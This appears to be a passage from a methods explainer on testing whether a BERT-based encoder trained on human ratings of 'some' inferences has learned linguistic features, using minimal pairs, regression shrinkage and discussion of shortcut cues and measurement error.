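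The new averages correlated with the originals at 0.68. If the conversation made no difference, the correlation should be near 0.83, as it would be for another independent group of raters. Comparing 0.68 with 0.93 instead would make the effect of removing the conversation look almost twice as large. The new ratings were also more concentrated around the middle of the scale. Schuster and colleagues conclude that people without the conversation were often unsure how strong the inference was, and that the encoder's representation of the conversation is inadequate. Li and colleagues later also left the conversation out of their encoder because adding it had not helped.

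Oddly, the encoder predicted the original ratings at 0.78 without the conversation as input, while people who hadn't seen the conversation matched them at only 0.68.

Part of the difference is noise, because the new human averages depend on which ten raters were chosen and the encoder's predictions don't. A standard correction divides each correlation by the square root of the reliability of every noisy measurement in it. If both sets of ratings have a reliability of 0.83, the corrected figures are 0.68 / 0.83 ≈ 0.82 for the people and 0.78 / √0.83 ≈ 0.86 for the encoder, which shrinks the gap from 0.10 to about 0.04. The gap may be smaller still, because ratings that cluster in the middle are usually less reliable, and a lower reliability would raise the corrected figure for the people.

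The rest may come from the encoder's training. A person who sees only the sentence "I sold some of them" doesn't know what "them" refers to and may well choose a rating near the middle. The encoder lacks that context too, but its training data included many sentences with "some of them", along with ratings from people who knew what the speakers were talking about. It can learn that informed raters usually give such sentences high ratings. The new raters were asked for their own judgment, not for a guess at what someone with the full conversation would have said.

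The encoder's higher figure is therefore poor evidence that it understands these sentences better than people do. It also doesn't show that the conversation is irrelevant, since words such as "them" in a sentence give some information about the conversation.

The same encoder, trained on the original ratings, predicted the new ones at only 0.66. Schuster and colleagues see this as further evidence that people behaved differently in the two experiments. It is weaker evidence than the 0.68, because noisier ratings would be harder for any model to predict. Training a second encoder on the new ratings would help separate these explanations. If it also reached only about 0.66 on held-out sentences, noise would be a likely cause.

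### The same score from a different cue

High accuracy on the 408 held-out sentences cannot come from coincidences that exist only in the 954 training sentences, because those would not help the encoder predict ratings for new sentences.

The accuracy also implies that the encoder's predictions correlate to some extent with the known features' combined score. By the estimates above, the features account for about 0.44 of the variance in the average ratings and rater noise for about 0.17, which leaves 0.39. If the predictions were uncorrelated with the combined score, their correlation with the average ratings could be at most √0.39, or 0.62, but it is 0.78.

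But as with the pronoun shortcut described earlier, this association does not mean that the encoder responds to the features themselves. A model that relies on another cue can even score exactly as well as one that responds to the partitive. Imagine two very simple models. Model A predicts 5 if the sentence contains "some of", and 3 otherwise. Model B ignores "some" altogether and predicts 5 if the word "the" appears anywhere in the sentence, and 3 otherwise. Someone tests both on ten sentences with these invented ratings:

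| Sentences | Human ratings | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with "some of the" | 5.5, 5.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Four with neither "some of" nor "the" | 3.5, 3.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 3 | 3 |
| "We kept some of them" | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| "Some kids walked to the park" | 4 | 3 | 5 |

Both models' predictions correlate with the ratings at exactly 0.80. The predictions differ on the last two sentences, but each model is one point off on both, so the difference does not affect the correlation. Only Model A's predictions are related to the partitive. For "Chris ate some cookies in the kitchen", Model A would predict 3 and Model B 5.

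"The" often follows "some of" in English, and a random split preserves that pattern in both the training and the test sentences. Any cue that regularly accompanies the partitive in telephone conversations will be as useful on the 408 held-out sentences as on the 954 training sentences, so adding more test sentences of the same kind would not necessarily help distinguish the two models. To tell them apart, a researcher needs sentences in which "some of" changes and "the" stays in place.

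## Minimal pairs: changing one feature of a sentence at a time

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in only one feature. Researchers write these pairs themselves because telephone conversations hardly ever contain two sentences that are identical apart from "some of". A trained network always gives the same output for the same input, so if its outputs for the two sentences differ, the change in wording caused the difference. A correlation on natural sentences cannot establish this dependence.

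### Averaging over pairs

One pair might behave oddly because of its particular words, so researchers average over many. With n pairs, the estimated effect of a feature is

D = (1/n) × Σ [f(xᵢ⁺) − f(xᵢ⁻)]

where xᵢ⁺ is the sentence in pair i that has the feature, xᵢ⁻ is its partner without the feature, and f is the network's predicted rating. One of the sentences that Schuster and colleagues wrote for their experiment is about farmers who milked goats. The table shows its four basic forms, leaving out the modifiers. The outputs are invented.

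| Role of the some-NP | Sentence | With "of the" | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject, active | Some (of the) farmers milked the goats | 4.9 | 4.1 | 0.8 |
| Object, active | The farmers milked some (of the) goats | 4.5 | 3.4 | 1.1 |
| By-phrase, passive | The goats were milked by some (of the) farmers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Subject, passive | Some (of the) goats were milked by the farmers | 4.8 | 4.2 | 0.6 |

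The partitive effect is the average of the last column, (0.8 + 1.1 + 0.7 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.8 points. The four outputs in the two subject rows average 4.5 and the other four average 3.9, so the effect of subject position is 0.6 points.

The subject comparison needs the passive sentences. With only active sentences, "some" in the subject would always go with farmers and "some" in the object with goats, so the network might have learned something about farmers instead. In the full set of four, "some farmers" and "some goats" each appear once as the subject and once elsewhere. "Some" also appears once in the subject and once elsewhere with each voice, active and passive, so neither the noun nor the voice can produce the average difference.

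### The 800 sentences

Schuster and colleagues wrote 25 base sentences, each with its own verb, noun phrases and modifiers. Every base sentence has the four forms in the table. In each form, the some-NP appears with or without "of the", with or without a modifier before the noun ("organic"), and with or without a modifier after it ("in the mountains"). This gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 variants per base sentence and 800 in all. The other noun phrase always begins with "the" and keeps its modifiers.

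All three effects went in the same direction as in Degen's regression on human data. The encoder's average prediction was higher with a partitive than without one, higher in subject position than in other positions, and lower for modified nouns than for unmodified ones.

Schuster and colleagues plot these averages along with the predictions for individual sentences, but they report neither a statistical test nor the size of the differences. The documentation of their code, *Implicature Strength Some*, does not mention any minimal-pair predictions, so anyone running a test would probably have to retrain the encoder.

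A suitable test would treat the 25 base sentences as the independent cases. The 800 sentences contain 400 partitive pairs, but the 16 pairs from one base sentence share nearly all their words, so counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. One simple test is to average the 16 differences within each base sentence and count how many of the 25 averages are positive. If the encoder had no consistent tendency, at least 18 of the 25 averages would have the same sign only about 4% of the time. This test would show whether the effect extends to other sentences of the same kind, but not whether a second encoder trained from different random starting values would behave the same way.

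A test would probably confirm the plotted difference for the partitive, since the human effect is large and the encoder predicts held-out ratings well. The result for modification is less certain because the human coefficient is only 0.12, and an encoder could easily show a difference of that size for a few base sentences but not the rest.

The strongest point that Schuster and colleagues make about these results is that the encoder had to cope with a new kind of text. It learned from transcripts of spontaneous speech, full of false starts and repairs, and they tested it on clean written sentences about chemists, pirates and psychoanalysts. Many things that accompany "some of" on the telephone do not appear in the 800 sentences, so a shortcut based on them would have failed. (The change was smaller for BERT, whose pretraining text was mostly edited prose.)

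The experiment does rule out two of the shortcuts described earlier. A model that relies on a pronoun at the end of the some-NP would show no partitive effect, because none of these phrases ends in a pronoun. A model that predicts 5 whenever "the" appears anywhere in the sentence would also show no effect, because the other noun phrase contains "the" in all 800 sentences.

### What else changes with each feature

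The experiment may not rule out a shortcut if the cue it relies on changes together with the feature. Each of the three comparisons has at least one such cue.

The partitive variants always add both "of" and "the", so the encoder might be responding to a "the" that closely follows "some", whether or not "of" stands between them. Pairs such as "The farmers milked some of my goats" and "The farmers milked some goats" would help test this, because they add the partitive without adding "the". If the effect disappeared, "the" would have been responsible. If it remained, the encoder could still be responding to the definite phrase, since "my goats" picks out a particular group just as "the goats" does. This is hard to avoid in English, because the phrase after "some of" is nearly always definite.

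The encoder might also respond to "of" wherever it occurs. "Some farmers milked the goats of the village" and "Some farmers milked the goats in the village" are the same length, and neither contains a partitive. A model that relies on the partitive should give them similar ratings, while one that relies on the word "of" should rate the first higher.

The existing sentences allow a rough version of this check. In eight of the 50 noun phrases, a modifier containing "of" follows the noun, as in "terms of the acquisition" and "chapters of the novel". If "of" alone raised the prediction, adding one of these modifiers should lower the rating less than adding a modifier like "in the mountains", or even raise it. Schuster and colleagues do not report this comparison.

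In every subject variant, "some" is the first word of the sentence. In the other farmers sentences it is the eighth or twelfth word, because the full version of the other noun phrase comes before it. An encoder that raised its prediction whenever "some" came early would therefore produce the same result as one that recognized subjects. The passive sentences don't separate these two explanations, since a passive subject also comes first.

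One way to separate position from subjecthood is to front the object, as in "Some of the goats the farmers milked". "Some" then comes first without being in the subject. But a fronted object is usually a topic, and Degen counted topics together with subjects in her regression, so a high prediction could mean that the encoder had learned the human category correctly rather than relying on position. A late subject would be more informative, as in "Early on Monday, before the rain reached the valley, some farmers milked the goats". If the encoder relied on position, its prediction should drop to the level of the object sentences. The matching object sentence would need the same opening phrase, so that both are equally long.

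**Length.** "Of the" adds two words, and the modifiers in the farmers sentences add between one and six. Degen found slightly higher ratings for longer sentences, so part of the partitive effect could be a length effect. Her coefficient suggests that this part is small. "Some farmers milked the brown goats who graze on the meadows" has 11 words, and "of the" makes it 13. At 0.15 points per unit of log length, the expected change is

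0.15 × ln(13/11) ≈ 0.03

which is negligible beside the human partitive effect of 0.91. The encoder could have learned a stronger relationship with length than people show, however. Adding a two-word filler such as "yesterday morning" to the shorter sentence would equalize the lengths. No filler is entirely neutral, so it would be better to use several different ones and average over them.

Sentence length is unlikely to explain the modification result. Adding modifiers makes the sentence longer, which should slightly raise the encoder's prediction if it follows the human pattern, but its predictions went down.

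None of these alternatives is especially plausible as a full explanation of the encoder's behaviour. The partitive result in particular would be surprising if the encoder had learned nothing about the sequence "some of the". The experiment does not show how general that knowledge is, for example whether it extends to "some of my" or "some of these".

### Two features without pairs and one that is hard to interpret

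Schuster and colleagues could not test previous mention in this way, because the chosen encoder receives only the target sentence and not the earlier conversation in which the speakers may have mentioned the goats. Two conversations that both end in "The farmers milked some goats" give the encoder identical input, so it produces the same output for both, whatever it has learned. Replacing "some goats" with "some of them" would signal previous mention, but it would also add a partitive and a pronoun. A proper test would need one of the encoders that also receive the conversation. A researcher could then change one earlier utterance from "They keep goats" to "They keep bees" and leave the target sentence unchanged.

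Strong and weak "some" look the same in writing, so there is no separate word to add or remove to change determiner strength. A writer can encourage the weak reading with, for example, "There are some farmers in the barn" and the strong reading with "Some farmers are in the barn." But "some farmers" is the ordinary subject only in the second sentence, so any difference could come from subject position rather than determiner strength.

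Modifiers are easy to add and remove, but it isn't clear how they should change the encoder's predictions. In the telephone data, a modifier lowers the human rating only when the some-NP has an old or inferable referent. Two thirds of the some-NPs do, which is partly why the overall human effect is negative. The 800 sentences, however, have no preceding conversation. Someone reading "Some organic farmers milked the goats" would probably take the farmers to be new, and for new referents the regression on human ratings predicts a small increase. The encoder's lower predictions match the average effect in the corpus but may well differ from how people would rate these sentences.

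The partitive complicates this further. "Some of the farmers" suggests that the farmers are already known, so people might respond to "organic" in one direction after "some of the" and in the other after plain "some". Reporting the modification effect separately for partitives and non-partitives would be a first step, but having people rate the sentences would be more direct. Schuster and colleagues report no such ratings, so the expected direction for all three features comes from a regression on other sentences. This extrapolation is reasonable for the partitive and subject position but shaky for modification.

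### From verb agreement to large benchmarks

Tests of this kind became common in research on grammar. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, examined subject-verb agreement, as in "the kid plays" and "the kids play". In most ordinary sentences, a network can get the verb right by copying the number of the nearest noun. They therefore looked separately at sentences where other nouns come between the subject and the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", where the nearest noun is singular but the verb is plural. Their LSTM, trained to predict the verb's number, made errors in 17% of the cases with four intervening nouns of the opposite number. Copying the nearest noun would have failed in all of these cases, so the network must have learned something better than that shortcut.

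In 2018, Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen turned the idea into a general test for language models. They generated pairs from templates and counted how often a model gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. BLiMP, a 2020 benchmark of English grammar, expanded this to 67 datasets with 67,000 pairs, according to *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026). *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025) generates agreement pairs in many languages from grammatically annotated corpora.

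Templates can make a test look larger than it is. *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) points out that many of Marvin and Linzen's agreement sentences were identical up to and including the verb. A model that reads from left to right has the same information at the verb in each, so they amount to one test case counted several times. Similar caution applies to the 32 variants of each base sentence in the inference experiment, although they are not exact duplicates.

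The grammar tests are easier to score than the inference experiment because one sentence in each pair is supposed to be wrong, so a researcher can count every pair as a success or a failure. The two cookie sentences are both fine, and the human effect is a matter of degree. A rise from 3.00 to 3.01 would be in the right direction but far too small to resemble the human response.

### Five methods on one phenomenon

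*Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (Warstadt, Cao and colleagues, 2019) applied five methods to a single piece of English grammar, negative polarity items, and showed how much the choice of method matters. Negative polarity items are words like "any" and "ever" that need a suitable environment, such as negation. "Mary hasn't eaten any cookies" is fine, but "Mary has eaten any cookies" is not. The word that makes "any" acceptable, called the licensor, also has to be in the right place. "Any cookies haven't been eaten" contains a negation but is still unacceptable, because "any" is outside the licensor's scope, the part of the sentence where the licensor has this effect.

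They generated 136,000 sentences covering nine kinds of environment. Most sentences came in sets of eight, covering every combination of three features: whether a licensor was present, whether a polarity item was present, and whether the item (or its replacement) was inside the scope of the licensor (or its replacement).

| Method | What counts as success | Result for BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability classification | A trained classifier labels single sentences correctly | Perfect when trained on the same environment; much weaker on some new ones |
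| Absolute minimal pairs | The classifier labels both sentences in a pair correctly | Weaker when the pair differs in licensor or scope |
| Gradient minimal pairs | The classifier scores the acceptable sentence higher | Nearly perfect throughout |
| Cloze test | BERT itself prefers the right word in a gap | 76–93% for polarity items; very uneven for licensors |
| Probing | A small classifier reads a feature from BERT's vectors | Near ceiling for the presence of a licensor; inconsistent for scope |

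The two minimal-pair methods use the same classifier and the same sentences. Suppose the classifier gives the acceptable sentence a 0.8 chance of being acceptable and the unacceptable one 0.7. The pair passes the gradient test because 0.8 is higher, but fails the absolute test because the classifier has labelled both sentences acceptable. Any pair that passes the absolute test also passes the gradient test, so gradient scores can never be lower than absolute scores. Warstadt and colleagues note that someone who had used only the gradient method might conclude that BERT's knowledge was nearly perfect. The other methods revealed clear differences between environments. For example, the classifier's correlation with the correct labels fell to 0.58 for simple questions when its training data had covered only the other eight environments.

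Their crudest model, which looked up a GloVe vector for each word and ignored word order, was nearly perfect on pairs that differed only in whether they contained a polarity item. Each set of eight sentences yields three such pairs, and in all three the acceptable sentence is the one without the polarity item. A model can therefore get them all right by always choosing the sentence with "often" over the one with "ever", without using any information about negation or scope. The GloVe model did worse than BERT on pairs that differed in licensor or scope.

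In the inference experiment, as in the gradient method, any rise in the average prediction counts. The experiment also lacks a crude baseline. The two sentences in each partitive pair differ only in the added "of the", so a model that ignored word order and had learned to associate the word "of" with high ratings would show a partitive effect. Running such a model on the 800 sentences would show which of the three effects require any knowledge of sentence structure. It might well fail to show the subject-position effect, since "Some farmers milked the goats" and "The farmers milked some goats" contain the same words.

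Warstadt and colleagues conclude that researchers should use several methods together, because a good overall result may hide differences and a model may do poorly on a test despite having real knowledge. All five of their methods indicated that BERT had learned a good deal about polarity items, but the results differed on how evenly that knowledge extended across environments and features.

### What minimal pairs measure in current language models

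Most recent work compares the probabilities that language models give to sentences. Probability depends on many things besides grammar, and Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, set out when a comparison can isolate grammar. In their analysis, a speaker first chooses a message m and then puts it into words, either grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then

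P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

summed over all messages and both values of g. A sentence can be improbable because it contains an error or because few people would want to say such a thing. GPT-2, an early language model, gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people usually talk about one moon. A fair pair has to hold the message constant, so that P(m) has nearly the same influence on both sentences.

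Hu and colleagues tested this account on 280,000 pairs in English and Chinese. The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as they should be if both depend on a shared message, and the correlation weakened as the meanings differed more. The models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of pairs. When the researchers pooled the sentences instead of pairing them, no scoring method separated the grammatical from the ungrammatical ones well. The account predicts this poor separation, since unpaired sentences carry very different messages, but critics had taken it as a sign that models have not learned grammaticality.

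The partitive pairs cannot meet the same standard. "Some of the cookies" implies a particular, known group of cookies and "some cookies" doesn't, so changing the form also changes the meaning. The encoder outputs a rating rather than a probability, so an unusual message does not automatically lower its output. But even a perfectly built pair would leave it unclear whether the encoder responds to the form "some of" or to the known group it implies. Degen's explanation of the human effect relies on that known group, so this ambiguity is not necessarily a flaw when comparing the encoder with people.

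Models can also solve many pairs using only short word sequences. *BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 12,000 polarity-item pairs in 33 languages. A 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it, chose correctly in 89.5% of the Finnish pairs, 62.3% of the English ones and 52.8% of the Czech ones. A high score in Finnish is therefore weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than the same score in Czech. Large multilingual models did worst on lower-resource languages and on pairs that simple models like this one could not solve. The partitive is an easy case for a 5-gram model because "some of the" is three adjacent words.

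Other recent studies question the labels. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) reports that benchmarks become easier for language models when language models, instead of people, confirm which sentence in a pair is acceptable. When Güven and colleagues asked people to review samples of their pairs, the reviewers found the intended contrast missing in 30% of their judgments on English pairs. The rate for the whole English set is probably lower, because the samples deliberately included pairs on which models had strongly preferred the wrong sentence.

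Results also depend on how researchers obtain a model's judgment. They can ask a current model directly whether a sentence is grammatical, but *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) describes a dispute over this method. One group found accuracy close to chance and a bias towards answering yes. Others replied that the question also tests whether a model can follow instructions, and that comparing probabilities gives results much closer to human judgments. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian benchmark, reports that adjusting probabilities for sentence length and word frequency can change the results. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) builds the same contrasts from common and rare words to test whether a model's preferences stay stable.

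A model's success on minimal pairs is also a poor guide to how much grammatical structure researchers can recover from its internal states, and vice versa. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) trained probes to recover the grammatical structure of sentences from the internal states of many language models, then checked whether the models did better on pairs whose structure the probe had recovered well. Only 8 of BLiMP's 67 datasets showed statistical evidence of this in at least five models. The probes may have picked up structure that the models don't use to choose between sentences, or the models may have solved many pairs without using grammatical structure.

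## Regression: whether the encoder's predictions account for the known features

A regression can test the encoder on the telephone sentences and their human ratings, rather than on minimal pairs that researchers wrote. Degen used a regression to estimate how many points each feature adds to a rating. If the encoder has learned the partitive's effect, its predictions for partitive sentences already include those points. Adding the predictions to the regression should then lower the number of points it estimates for the partitive itself.

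Schuster and colleagues fitted two regressions to the ratings. The original regression included only the hand-coded features, and the extended regression added the encoder's prediction for each sentence. They then checked whether each feature's coefficient was closer to zero in the extended regression.

### Fitting and comparing the two regressions

Both are Bayesian versions of Degen's regression. Instead of a single best estimate for each coefficient, a Bayesian regression gives a posterior distribution, which specifies how probable each possible value is, given the data. To compare the two partitive coefficients, Schuster and colleagues drew one value at random from each distribution and noted which was closer to zero. They repeated this a million times and did the same for the other features. The share of draws in which the extended value was closer to zero is the estimated probability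 that the coefficient shrank. (The caption of their results figure describes the comparison the other way round, as if the marked coefficients had grown, but the text describes decreases throughout.)

The predictions have to be for sentences outside the training data, because the encoder has enough parameters to fit the ratings of its training sentences almost perfectly. A sentence's features add almost nothing once the regression contains its average rating. If Schuster and colleagues had used predictions for training sentences in the extended regression, every coefficient would therefore have fallen to about zero, and a network that had only memorized 954 ratings would have passed the test.

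The 408 held-out sentences avoid this problem but are too few to give precise estimates, especially for the interactions between features. Schuster and colleagues therefore used six-fold cross-validation. They divided all 1,362 sentences into six parts of 227, trained the encoder on five parts, and recorded its predictions for the sixth. They repeated this, holding out a different part each time, until they had an out-of-sample prediction for every sentence.

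Those predictions come from six separately trained networks, none of which is the encoder in the minimal-pair experiment. The result therefore describes what this design tends to learn from these ratings. There is also a small data leak, because Schuster and colleagues had used 954 of the sentences to choose the design, including the BERT layer. They repeated the analysis on the 408 sentences they had not used for those choices and found the same qualitative pattern, though with wide intervals.

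### Which coefficients shrank

The coefficients of all six features and two interactions shrank. Schuster and colleagues plot the new values without listing them, but they describe how much of each effect the predictions accounted for.

| Feature | Effect of adding the predictions | Is the feature in the encoder's input? |
|---|---|---|
| Partitive | Predictions explain most of what it explained | Yes, as "of" after "some" |
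| Subject position | Predictions explain most of what it explained | Yes, through word order |
| Modification | Predictions explain most of what it explained | Yes, as extra words around the noun |
| Determiner strength | Predictions explain a lot of what it explained | No word marks it |
| Previous mention | Coefficient smaller | No, it depends on earlier utterances |
| Sentence length | Coefficient smaller | Yes, up to 30 tokens |

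Schuster and colleagues conclude that the encoder learned associations between features and inference strength, and did not just explain variation specific to individual sentences. This follows, because predictions that captured only sentence-specific variation would not have changed the features' coefficients.

The held-out correlation of 0.78 was already reason to expect the coefficients to shrink somewhat. A perfect predictor would output the best possible estimate of each sentence's rating given its words. Its output would already reflect anything in the words that affects the ratings, so the coefficient of every feature that the words determine would fall to zero. The closer a real encoder comes to this ideal, the more the coefficients have to shrink. The regression adds a breakdown by feature, which could have shown, for example, that the encoder handled the partitive well but had no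 information about subjects.

The result for modification is less impressive than it looks in the table. Its coefficient in the human data was only 0.12, so there was very little for the encoder's predictions to account for.

The result for previous mention is more revealing because the coefficient shrank even though the encoder received only the target sentence. The encoder must have picked up something in the sentence that tends to accompany previous mention, perhaps a pronoun such as "them" or a definite phrase such as "the cookies". For the partitive, the same pattern of results could arise from the feature itself or from something that accompanies it.

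### Determiner strength

The result for determiner strength surprised Schuster and colleagues most, because strong and weak "some" are the same word. "And some people don't vote" scored 3.3 for similarity to the version without "some", so its "some" counts as strong, and raters scored the inference 5.2. "Well, we could use some rain up here" scored 6.7 for similarity, so its "some" counts as weak, and raters scored the inference 2.1.

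Schuster and colleagues propose a distributional explanation, in which the two uses of "some" occur in different contexts. Weak "some" often follows "there is" or "there are", while strong "some" seldom does. It also matters whether the predicate describes a lasting property ("are intelligent"), which linguists call individual-level, or a passing state ("are in the garden"). BERT was pretrained largely to guess hidden words from their contexts, so its vectors contain a good deal of information about which contexts go with which use. The layers trained on the ratings could then have linked those contexts to weak or strong inferences.

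In this explanation, Schuster and colleagues list individual-level predicates among the contexts where weak "some" occurs, which is backwards. According to Degen, weak determiners strongly tend not to occur with such predicates. This fits intuition, since "Some farmers are intelligent" contrasts these farmers with others and does not simply introduce a few. The explanation works equally well with the correction, because it needs only a difference in distribution. Degen also warns that linguists have found counterexamples to each of these diagnostics, so the encoder would have had to combine several weak signals.

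Nobody has tested the explanation on this encoder. One test would be to code each sentence for "there is" or "there are" and for the type of predicate, and add these codes to both regressions. If the encoder tracks determiner strength through these features, the strength coefficient should shrink much less when the predictions are added, because the regression would already contain the information the predictions supplied.

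### Why a coefficient shrinks

The size of the drop follows from a short piece of algebra. It is exact for ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a regression by minimizing squared errors, and approximate for the mixed-effects regressions used here. Let x be a feature, such as 1 for partitives and 0 for other sentences, let p be the encoder's prediction, and let y be the human rating. The other features can stay in every equation without changing the argument, so they are left out. The original regression is

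y = c·x + error

and the extended one is

y = c′·x + b·p + error

The encoder's predictions also vary with the feature, which a third regression describes:

p = a·x + remainder

Here a is the difference in the encoder's prediction that goes with the feature. The coefficient b is the difference in the human rating that goes with one more point of prediction, among sentences that have the same value of the feature. Substituting the third equation into the second gives

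y = (c′ + a·b)·x + (b·remainder + error)

Least squares makes both the remainder and the error uncorrelated with x. The last equation is therefore the original regression in another form, and the coefficients of x must be equal:

c = c′ + a·b

so the drop, c − c′, equals a × b.

Suppose the original partitive coefficient is 0.90. The encoder's predictions are 0.8 points higher for partitives, so a = 0.8. Among sentences of the same kind, the human rating is 0.9 points higher for each additional point in the prediction, so b = 0.9. The drop is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and the extended coefficient is 0.90 − 0.72 = 0.18. A researcher would report that the predictions account for 80% of the partitive effect.

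The formula also covers cases where the encoder gets the feature wrong. If its predictions were lower for partitives, a would be negative and the coefficient would grow. If they were much too high, with a = 1.2, the drop would be 1.08 and the new coefficient would be −0.18. Because −0.18 and 0.18 have the same magnitude, comparing magnitudes cannot distinguish an encoder that exaggerates the partitive effect from one that slightly understates it.

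Statisticians use the same subtraction to study mediation, in which a cause acts through an intermediate step, and confounding, in which a third variable makes two others vary together. The arithmetic is identical, so telling them apart requires outside knowledge. Here, the drop measures how much the encoder's prediction and the feature overlap in what they explain about the ratings. The prediction is neither a mediator nor a confounder, because no rater saw it. The drop would mean the same for any other number added to the regression, such as a language model's surprisal.

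### The same drop from a correlate

Nothing in the formula refers to how the network arrives at its predictions. In the example, a = 0.8 because the predictions are 0.8 points higher for partitives on average. A network that adds 0.8 points whenever "of" follows "some" would produce this difference. So would a network that adds a full point whenever the sentence contains "the", if 90% of partitives and 10% of other sentences contain it:

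a = (0.9 × 1) − (0.1 × 1) = 0.8

If sentences with "the" also tend to get higher human ratings within each group, b can be 0.9 for this network too. The coefficient then falls from 0.90 to 0.18, as before, even though removing "of" from a sentence would leave the network's prediction unchanged.

The comparison can even make the wrong network look better. In the earlier example, Model A predicts 5 for sentences with "some of", Model B predicts 5 for sentences with "the", and both predict 3 otherwise. In the ten invented sentences on which the two models scored equally well, the sentences with "some of" have an average human rating of 4.8 and the others 3.2, so the original coefficient for the partitive is 1.6.

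Model B's predictions average 4.6 for the partitives and 3.4 for the others, so a = 1.2. For the same data, b = 0.5. The partitive coefficient therefore drops by 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6, to 1.0.

Model A's predictions are the partitive feature on a different scale. The extended regression has no unique solution, because any division of the 1.6 points between feature and prediction fits equally well. In a Bayesian regression, the researcher's prior assumptions would determine the division. Adding random noise to Model A's predictions gives the regression a unique solution. But the noise is unrelated to the ratings, so in a large sample b would be close to zero and the partitive's coefficient would stay at about 1.6. A researcher who looked only at the shrinkage would conclude that Model B had learned something about the partitive and Model A had not.

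This is because b depends on what a network has learned beyond the features in the regression. A feature's coefficient shrinks only if the predictions also track differences in ratings among sentences with the same features. A lack of shrinkage is therefore poor evidence that a network has failed to learn a feature. This does not undermine the positive results for the real encoder, whose held-out predictions explain considerably more of the variance than the hand-coded features do. But the amount of shrinkage reflects both how well the encoder has learned the feature and how accurate it is in general.

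A researcher could estimate *a* directly by regressing the encoder's predictions on the hand-coded features, then compare the coefficients with the human ones. A value of 0.85 for the partitive, for instance, would mean that the encoder's predictions vary with the partitive almost as much as people's ratings do (0.91). Schuster and colleagues do not report this regression. Like the original test, it would establish only association, but its coefficients would be in rating points and wouldn't depend on *b*.

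To rule out a correlate, a researcher can add it as a feature. If both regressions include "the", a network that relied entirely on "the" would have the same average prediction for partitives and other sentences once "the" is held constant, so a would be zero and the partitive coefficient would not change. This works only for correlates that researchers have thought of and coded. The minimal-pair experiment is a stronger check, and it has already ruled out a network that responds to "the" anywhere in the sentence.

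### Errors in the coded features

A regression can control for a feature only as well as that feature is coded. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate this with ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. In a simulation of 120 summer days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature brought the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Westfall and Yarkoni then replaced the temperature with people's ratings of how hot the day felt. They set the reliability of these ratings, the share of their variance that is not error, to 0.40, which they consider fairly typical for a single question in psychology. Controlling for the ratings left a correlation of 0.33. Across 10,000 repetitions, ice cream sales appeared to predict deaths independently of temperature 92% of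 the time.

Rated determiner strength may be an imperfect measure of strength, because it is an average of people's judgments and 99 of the values are random draws. If so, the regression attributes part of the effect of strength to the partitive, which nearly always occurs with a strong "some".

A small calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one more point of true strength raises the rating by 0.5, that partitives are one point stronger than other sentences on average, and that the reliability of the strength ratings within each group is 0.6. The regression then recovers only 0.6 of the strength effect, and the remaining 0.4 shows up in the partitive coefficient:

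0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.2

The partitive would appear to add 0.2 points even if it had no effect. An encoder that had learned about strong and weak "some" from cues like "there are", but nothing about the partitive, could then shrink the partitive coefficient by accounting for some of those 0.2 points. With these invented values, the error is too small to explain the coefficient of 0.91, most of which disappeared when the encoder's predictions were added to the regression. The error matters more for small effects, such as that of modification.

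Error in a feature can also exaggerate the drop in that feature's own coefficient. If the encoder has picked up some of the true differences in strength, its prediction is a second measurement of strength. The regression then divides the effect of strength between two noisy measurements, so the coefficient of the human strength ratings falls, and it falls further the noisier those ratings are. Part of the drop reflects what the encoder has learned about strength, but part comes from noise in the ratings. The partitive doesn't have this problem because it is hard to miscode. A larger proportional drop for one feature than for another is therefore not reliable evidence that the encoder learned that feature better.

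A larger sample would not help, because more data would only narrow the interval around the wrong value. In Westfall and Yarkoni's calculations for measures with a reliability of 0.40, the false positive rate rises from 19% with 300 observations to 76% with 30,000, even though they assumed weaker correlations for the larger sample.

### Two regressions on the same data

Schuster and colleagues drew the values for the original and extended coefficients separately, even though both regressions use the same ratings. If the sample happens to include a few partitives with unusually high ratings, the partitive coefficient will be too high in both regressions. Subtracting one coefficient from the other cancels this shared error, but not when the values are drawn separately.

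Suppose that both coefficients have a standard error of 0.09 and that their errors correlate at 0.8. Treated as independent, their difference has a standard error of

√(0.09² + 0.09²) ≈ 0.13

whereas the correct figure is

√(0.09² + 0.09² − 2 × 0.8 × 0.09²) ≈ 0.06

A drop of 0.15 is a little over one standard error by the first calculation and more than two and a half by the second. Separate draws therefore make the test too cautious, and some real decreases may have gone unmarked. Taking more draws does not correct this, because even a million draws only reduce the random error in the estimated probability, to about 0.0005 at most, and add no information about the sentences.

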